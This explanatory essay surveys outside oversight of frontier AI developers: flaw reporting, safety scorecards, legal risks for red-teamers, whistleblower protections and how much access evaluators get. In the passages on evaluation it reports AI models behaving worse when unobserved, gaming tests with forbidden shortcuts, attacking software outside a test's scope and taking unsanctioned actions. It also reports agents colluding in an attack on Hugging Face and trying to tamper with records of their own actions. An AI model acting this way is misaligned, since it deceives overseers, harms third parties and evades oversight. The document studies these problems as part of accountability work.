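Users have far more conversations with a model than testers do, so they come across failures that tests miss. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They propose a standard report form and a central body that would pass each report to every company concerned. California's SB 53 already requires the state to run a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents.

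User complaints are better for discovering problems than for ranking companies. A developer with 500 million users will attract more complaints than one with 5 million, even if its model is safer.

Outsiders can also compare what a company publishes with what it has promised or the law requires. Researchers did this and found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries of their training data. Outsiders can also track how a company's promises change over time. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

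Publicity sometimes changes what companies do. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite audits of predictive policing systems that caused a public outcry and led to the systems being suspended or modified. They also warn that disclosure does not guarantee accountability.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

Scorecards rank companies against their rivals and are meant to make bad publicity harder to ignore. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

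The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
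|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers thought even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for this. They also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU and has signed the whole Code of Practice, so a signature is no guarantee of a good grade. (The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the C in its table fits the way the institute converted the other scores.)

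#### Companies that do not answer

Reviewers can use public evidence to grade a company that ignores the survey, so it does not fail automatically. But answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If those indicators had equal weight, answering would account for a sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points.

That could still matter when scores are close. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. An extra 0.07 points would also have raised xAI from an F to a D-. The greater disadvantage of not answering is probably that reviewers never learn about good practices a company has kept private.

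#### Objections to the grades

The index partly measures how much companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official statements are true. A careful but secretive company may therefore get a worse grade than a careless one with well-written documents.

The reviewers' freedom to choose weights is also a problem, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Nobody outside can check whether one severe reviewer changed a company's position.

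A more serious objection is that the institute has its own political aims. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can run excellent tests and still oppose a ban, so the indicator measures the company's politics more than its safety practices.

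These objections are good reasons to disregard small differences, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. They don't explain the gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral, which is too large to come from one or two disputed indicators. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so a company that thinks its grade is unfair can point to the mistake.

### The legal risks for researchers

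Outside testers may break a company's terms of service even if they mean no harm. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues found that leading developers' terms prohibited much of the work needed to discover flaws, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. When the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted pictures, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues also knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts during public-interest research.

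Losing an account is the most likely penalty, but American law creates other risks.

| Source of risk | What a researcher might do | What could happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Try to make a model break its rules | A closed account or a claim for breach of contract | Promises from some companies |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Use a computer system without authorisation | A lawsuit or prosecution | A Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers |
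| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Bypass a technical lock on copyrighted material | A lawsuit, or prosecution if done wilfully for profit | An exemption for security research |
| Laws on illegal content | Make a model produce illegal images | Prosecution | A company's permission is no defence |

The protections are limited. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should decline such cases, but researchers cannot enforce the policy in court, and companies can still sue them. The copyright exemption does not protect researchers from liability under other laws.

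In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reduced one of the risks by holding that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. A researcher who asks forbidden questions from a valid account is therefore probably safer than one who opens a new account after a ban.

Copyright law has also become somewhat clearer. In 2024 the Library of Congress, which can grant exemptions from section 1201, concluded that several common methods do not violate it. Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers* reports that these include re-registering after a ban, getting around limits on the number of queries, and prompt injection, which means feeding a model text designed to override its instructions.

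But the Library refused to exempt AI research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, thought researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. She was right that a copyright exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) began its next three-yearly review in June and issued a notice of proposed rules on 28 October.

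### Facebook's actions in 2021

Facebook's dispute with New York University's Ad Observatory shows how a company can stop outside research without going to court. The researchers had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them, and the project revealed how advertisers were targeting voters. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said that the extension collected data in breach of Facebook's terms and that its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect privacy.

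The FTC publicly rejected that explanation, saying the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect information about users' friends.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, used a similar extension with about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts Instagram promoted. After Facebook complained that the project broke its terms and warned of "more formal engagement", AlgorithmWatch ended it in July 2021. Facebook denied threatening to sue. A small organisation may still give up at the prospect of a lawsuit, even if it thinks it would win.

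AI developers are in a stronger position to resist outside scrutiny than Facebook was. Many social media posts are public, but a chatbot's answers are normally visible only to the user who asked, and most of the leading models require an account. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to test models.

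### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to provide one, and more than 350 people eventually signed an open letter supporting the idea.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed a responsible disclosure policy. The company would not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary, so a criminal could not get protection just by claiming to do research.

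The technical half would prevent the company from suspending researchers' accounts. This is harder to arrange because a request for help with a weapon looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a terrorist, and the company has to respond before anyone can investigate. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspend. An appeal would be easier to introduce but would leave researchers locked out while they waited.

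A company's promise cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, so Longpre and colleagues also wanted governments to protect responsible testing that might otherwise be criminal.

#### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI responded first. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research", but left the boundaries unclear.

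Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as respecting users' confidential data. The companies may normally delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days. But the promise is in a measure about evaluators the company has given access to, so a researcher with an ordinary account may not be able to rely on it.

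In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research on their own systems, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties sue them. The announcement did not name any AI developer that had adopted it.

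Lawmakers have done less. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbour in ten state bills on frontier AI, four of which had become law. disclose.io campaigns for researchers' protection, but it says the bills do not make researchers liable for anything either. It worries that developers will block more legitimate security work to show that they are preventing cyberattacks.

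Filters can already have this effect. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial models refused to help its staff analyse the evidence, so the staff used an open-weight model. Connecticut's law offers a partial remedy by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes tests that the system's owner has approved. disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition and to add that developers need not restrict such tests.

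Brundage and colleagues point out that companies need not wait for a law. They could publish clear permission to test, open a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate. Few have done all of this, which suggests that the others value the power to stop unwelcome research, or at least see little reason to give it up.

### What researchers owe to others

Outside research can threaten privacy, though Facebook's claim to be protecting it was unconvincing in the Ad Observatory's case. People who donate their chatbot conversations to a study may also reveal details about friends, patients or colleagues who never agreed to take part. Researchers should collect only the data they need and remove identifying details before sharing it.

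Outside researchers also have to avoid helping attackers. A researcher who finds a reliable way to make a model write malicious code should normally tell the developer first and allow time for a fix before publishing. That delay needs a limit, or a company could suppress a finding by never fixing the flaw. If the same method works on other companies' models, those companies need a warning too.

Researchers should also be fair to the company, especially when it has refused to cooperate and readers may be ready to believe the worst. A report should identify the model version, the date and the number of attempts. A model that gives dangerous instructions on the first request is a different problem from one that does so once in 10,000 tries. Researchers should ask the company for comment and not treat silence as an admission.

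### Unreleased models and internal use

The public cannot test a model that it cannot use. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to internal use of its models. OpenAI said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Outsiders without permission would have had to wait even longer to test the models.

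Even after a product is released, outsiders cannot see the training data, the monitoring logs or how the developer decided to release it. They may not be able to tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights without the filter.

The attack on Hugging Face became known outside OpenAI because Hugging Face noticed it. If the agents had done damage only inside OpenAI's own network, the public would have had to rely on the company or its employees to disclose it.

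### Employees who speak out

Employees can see what public testing misses. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of AI companies, most from OpenAI, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism and to create anonymous channels for reporting risks. Employees published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Open letters can show the public that staff are worried, but a regulator also needs documents, dates and names. An employee who supplies those takes a much greater risk than one who signs a letter.

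Company policies protect whistleblowers unevenly. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers thought several companies' conduct fell short of their policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Whatever OpenAI's reason for dismissing safety researchers who had dealt with outside evaluators, the dismissals may also make their former colleagues more cautious.

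The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act and exchange messages with officials without revealing who they are. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches. An employer may not dismiss or demote them for reporting, and if it does so after a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It protects people who go to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but might have trouble enforcing the directive against an American employer.

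In the United States, a whistleblower's legal protection depends on the subject of the report and who makes it. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud. It also gives employees immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity doesn't cover sending the secrets to a journalist. A Senate bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would specifically protect reports about AI dangers.

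California's SB 53 already protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. A product manager who noticed the same danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law. Much of what worries safety researchers, such as a rushed test or a model that behaves strangely in the laboratory, may not be illegal.

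## Does access by consent produce reliable findings?

Whistleblowers are rare and the public can test a model only once it is released, so most of what outsiders learn before then comes from evaluators whom the developer has let in. Defenders of oversight by agreement expect these evaluators to publish unfavorable findings and developers to act on them. Critics expect the tests to be short and narrow, and expect evaluators to soften their reports to keep their access.

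### How long testers get

Testers rarely get the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as adequate. The examples below come from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The list draws on evaluators' reports and on system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so any single entry could be wrong.

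| Model | Outside evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI, November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
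| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Three weeks is about 15 business days, and SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays. The times listed don't decline steadily, since METR had more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, and the list omits the many models whose developers never disclosed how long outsiders had. But according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the voluntary system for this, saying of developers that "you have to stay on their good side."

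A short test need not produce a misleading report if the evaluator admits it ran out of time. miclchen records that Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release and a second version two days later. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long, and Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. Readers therefore knew that Apollo had not cleared the model, but Anthropic released it without the assessment.

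Longer testing doesn't guarantee a more useful report. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in 2025, xAI reported the longest period of outside testing, at more than five weeks, followed by Google DeepMind at three to five. Neither company named its evaluators. Google paid its evaluators, and its own staff rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports. METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 is more useful to readers because METR published it in full under its own name.

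### Tests that a model recognises

An evaluator with plenty of time can still get the wrong answer if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes two experiments on OpenAI's o3 model that measured this effect. When the researchers removed the reasoning in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, when they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run either experiment, because both required editing the model's reasoning.

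A model may also recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of this unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that appeared in the written reasoning. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the figures come from Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own tests.

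A compulsory test with black-box access would have the same problem, so this objection applies more to shallow access than to consent. In practice, though, the two are connected, because a developer that can refuse access altogether can also grant only shallow access.

### Who controls the report

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. Proposals under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any such ban presumably applies to individual evaluators rather than their organizations.

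Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish, and that it kept the right to approve reports only from new evaluators. OpenAI repeated that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. Neither reply rules out critics' greatest fear, because a company can remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions without changing the conclusions themselves.

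A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely use such terms, but the terms do more harm in AI evaluation because, as another source told Reuters, the information a company most wants to protect can also show how risky its model is. OpenAI, for example, removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A reader would need that context to judge whether OpenAI's next model might behave the same way.

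METR acknowledges how much its reports depend on a company's restraint. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June evaluation of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sides understood informally that the staff would look only for confidential material, and METR (2026) says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

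### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September a technology news site, The Information, had reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected the three of passing secrets about model design to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on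 the Signal app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The researchers deny sharing company secrets. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier.

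The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Most employers would worry if they found disappearing messages on an unapproved app after a leak, and the reason OpenAI gave Wang had no obvious connection to outside evaluators. But OpenAI has not publicly identified a secret that any of the three shared. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

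The dismissals could make employees less candid whichever account is true. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. Wang worried that they would not tell auditors what was happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of its staff. The researchers also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. So far it has not, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

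### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

Companies' records on earlier promises give some idea of whether they would act on bad news when no law required it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (J. Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration, using only public information. OpenAI did best with 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

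The companies had also promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1. For those weeks, people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro without knowing whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities, though Google could reply that the promise set no deadline.

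At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and scored them between 8% and 35%. The criteria came from industries with a long history of managing dangerous technology, so the scale is demanding. Still, most of the companies had not specified the level of ability at which they would pause development, so an outside evaluator could not have shown that a model had reached it.

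Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An evaluator that found Anthropic's safeguards inadequate could previously have pointed to the pledge, but now the company's response may depend on how close its competitors are.

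### Unwelcome findings

Evaluators who work by agreement have nevertheless published findings that embarrassed developers. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model exploited flaws in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

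| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. The embarrassing result came from METR's own tests, but this reassuring conclusion relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

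The UK's AI Security Institute also published unwelcome results about OpenAI's models. On 28 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had attacked software outside the scope of a simulated security test more often than earlier models. Astra completed such an attack in about 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%, while GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyberattack filters. It also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

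In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats, including that no human defenders were present and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the results came out two weeks after OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had tested an earlier version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

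AISI has also disclosed its own failures. In August it reported that an agent had taken an unsanctioned action during an exercise in which the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It later described changes to the security of its tests.

#### Six days at OpenAI

The August report on the Hugging Face attack was the most detailed of these. Two METR employees and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions.

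OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Until the third visit, they thought a word the agents often used meant a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent. If the work had ended after two days, they would have published a less accurate report.

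Even with six days, METR's investigators could not read most of the material themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. This influence is close to what critics of access by consent predict, although METR deserves credit for disclosing it.

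The reports show that evaluators who need a developer's permission do sometimes publish bad news. But most of that news was about what models could do or had done, and the company's own conduct received less scrutiny. OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the quality of its own inquiry. When METR and Redwood did examine OpenAI's monitoring that summer, the public got only a broad summary. A developer may also find it easier to accept a report that its model is alarmingly capable than one that its managers were careless, because the first can attract customers.

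There is less evidence that developers act on what evaluators find. OpenAI changed its gpt-oss experiment after outside assessors made recommendations, but the published accounts of the Astra tests do not mention OpenAI delaying a release because of those tests.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors in other industries have faced the same conflict of interest for much longer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers worked with the state regulator and left about half the factories under the existing system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck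 some of their measurements. In the second year they also rewarded auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but rechecks put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was mainly the incentives rather than a few dishonest individuals.

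Bond ratings also depended on who paid for them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) looked at the early 1970s, when the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After it also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

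METR avoids part of this conflict by refusing payment for its risk assessments, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits during the August investigation. The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were paid, but factories also lost the power to choose their auditors, and the auditors knew that someone might check their work. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much refusing payment achieves by itself. Frontier developers still choose most of their private evaluators, and outsiders can rarely repeat a test on an unreleased model.

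The comparison has limits. A factory could choose from many other auditors if one was too strict, whereas a frontier developer has few credible evaluators to choose from. Pollution auditors also measured a known substance against a legal limit. AI evaluators have more room for honest disagreement, which makes a softened report harder to detect.

### The developers that nobody examined

Selection bias occurs when the cases people can observe differ systematically from the ones they can't. When access requires consent, reports cover only developers that agreed to it. Suppose there are 20 new models, eight of them seriously flawed, and developers are more willing to let testers in when they expect a good result.

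| | Sound models | Flawed models | Share that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer admits testers | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Developer refuses | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| All models | 12 | 8 | 40% |

If the testers found every flaw and published everything, their reports would be accurate about the 12 models they examined. Anyone who assumed that the other eight were similar would expect one or two of them to be flawed, when six were.

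The real proportions are unknown, and the bias could go the other way if the most open developers also had the most dangerous models. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing of models from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR's findings about OpenAI are almost no evidence about those three companies.

A similar bias can affect the developers that agree. OpenAI chose the dates covered by the August investigation, and those dates excluded earlier misbehaviour during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. Outsiders also do not know how many evaluations ended without a public report, so they cannot tell whether four unwelcome reports represent every unwelcome discovery evaluators made or, say, four out of 40.

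### What data would settle the question

A public register could supply the missing total. Developers and evaluators would record each evaluation before it began, including the model, the questions and the time allowed, so anyone could later see which ones had produced no report. Researchers have used registration records this way in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US medicines regulator with the published literature. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the regulator's analysis.

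A register wouldn't reveal what an evaluator had missed. To find that out, a second team would have to test the same version of the model with more time, deeper access and no need for the developer's goodwill, much as the second team in Gujarat rechecked the auditors. If these repeat tests often found serious problems missing from the first report, the critics would be right, and if they rarely did, the case for agreements would be much stronger. It would take years to be sure, because few frontier models appear each year. Even if repeat tests of 20 models found nothing new, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

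Complete incident records would provide another check. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations. Researchers could then compare evaluators' predictions about a model with its later behaviour. An outside body could also keep the unredacted reports and publish them once the trade secrets had lost their value, so that readers could judge whether the redactions had hidden anything important about risk.

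Learning about developers that refuse would require testing their models as well. Researchers can already test the open-weight models of DeepSeek and Alibaba. For models that a company keeps on its own servers, a full comparison would probably require a power like the European Commission's under Article 92.

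## Does pressure bring developers in or drive them away?

The power to test a model achieves little if the developer can ignore it or leave the country. Supporters of pressure expect developers to give way once refusing harms them more than granting access would. Sceptics expect them to withdraw their products or seek protection from their own governments. Both outcomes have occurred, although the clearest case of pressure working involved accountants rather than AI developers.

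### The threat to delist Chinese companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, the Chinese government refused to let the board inspect audit firms in China, citing sovereignty and state secrets. From March 2020, Chinese law also barred people from giving securities records to foreigners without official permission.

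A month later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that about $300 million of its sales were fake. Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required trading in a company's shares to stop if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

In August 2022 China signed an agreement to let the inspectors in. More than 30 of them spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and on 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The inspectors had examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

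The threat was credible because the trading ban was automatic, so no official had to choose between punishing Alibaba and avoiding a quarrel with Beijing. By the summer of 2022, American regulators had publicly named more than 150 companies at risk. China also knew that allowing inspections would end the threat, since dozens of other countries already allowed the same ones.

China had other reasons to settle. Its economy was weak in 2022, and its companies needed foreign capital. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept, because inspectors would be less likely to see sensitive records. If so, the threat brought most companies under inspection partly because it led a few to leave.

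A government that copied this law for AI would face several difficulties. Inspectors have long-established methods for checking an audit, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about how much access they need. The European Union can fine a developer or restrict its model, but the Commission must decide to do so in each case. The Chinese companies wanted to be on the American stock market, which only the country making the demand could offer. The leading American AI developers already have that market, and their own government is not asking for comparable access on behalf of anyone else.

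### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In late January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

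DeepSeek's argument that EU privacy law didn't apply to it was weak, because that law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But DeepSeek had no Italian office and its product was free, so Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, had little leverage. It could make the chatbot harder to obtain but couldn't force DeepSeek to answer its questions.

OpenAI had reacted differently to a similar order in March 2023. It withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it within a month after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and hoped to expand in Europe, so it had more to lose.

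DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator objected to how it handled data. It admitted that it had neglected Korean law, appointed a local representative and restored the app in April. In Italy, the competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts. The company's privacy dispute with the Garante was still unsettled then.

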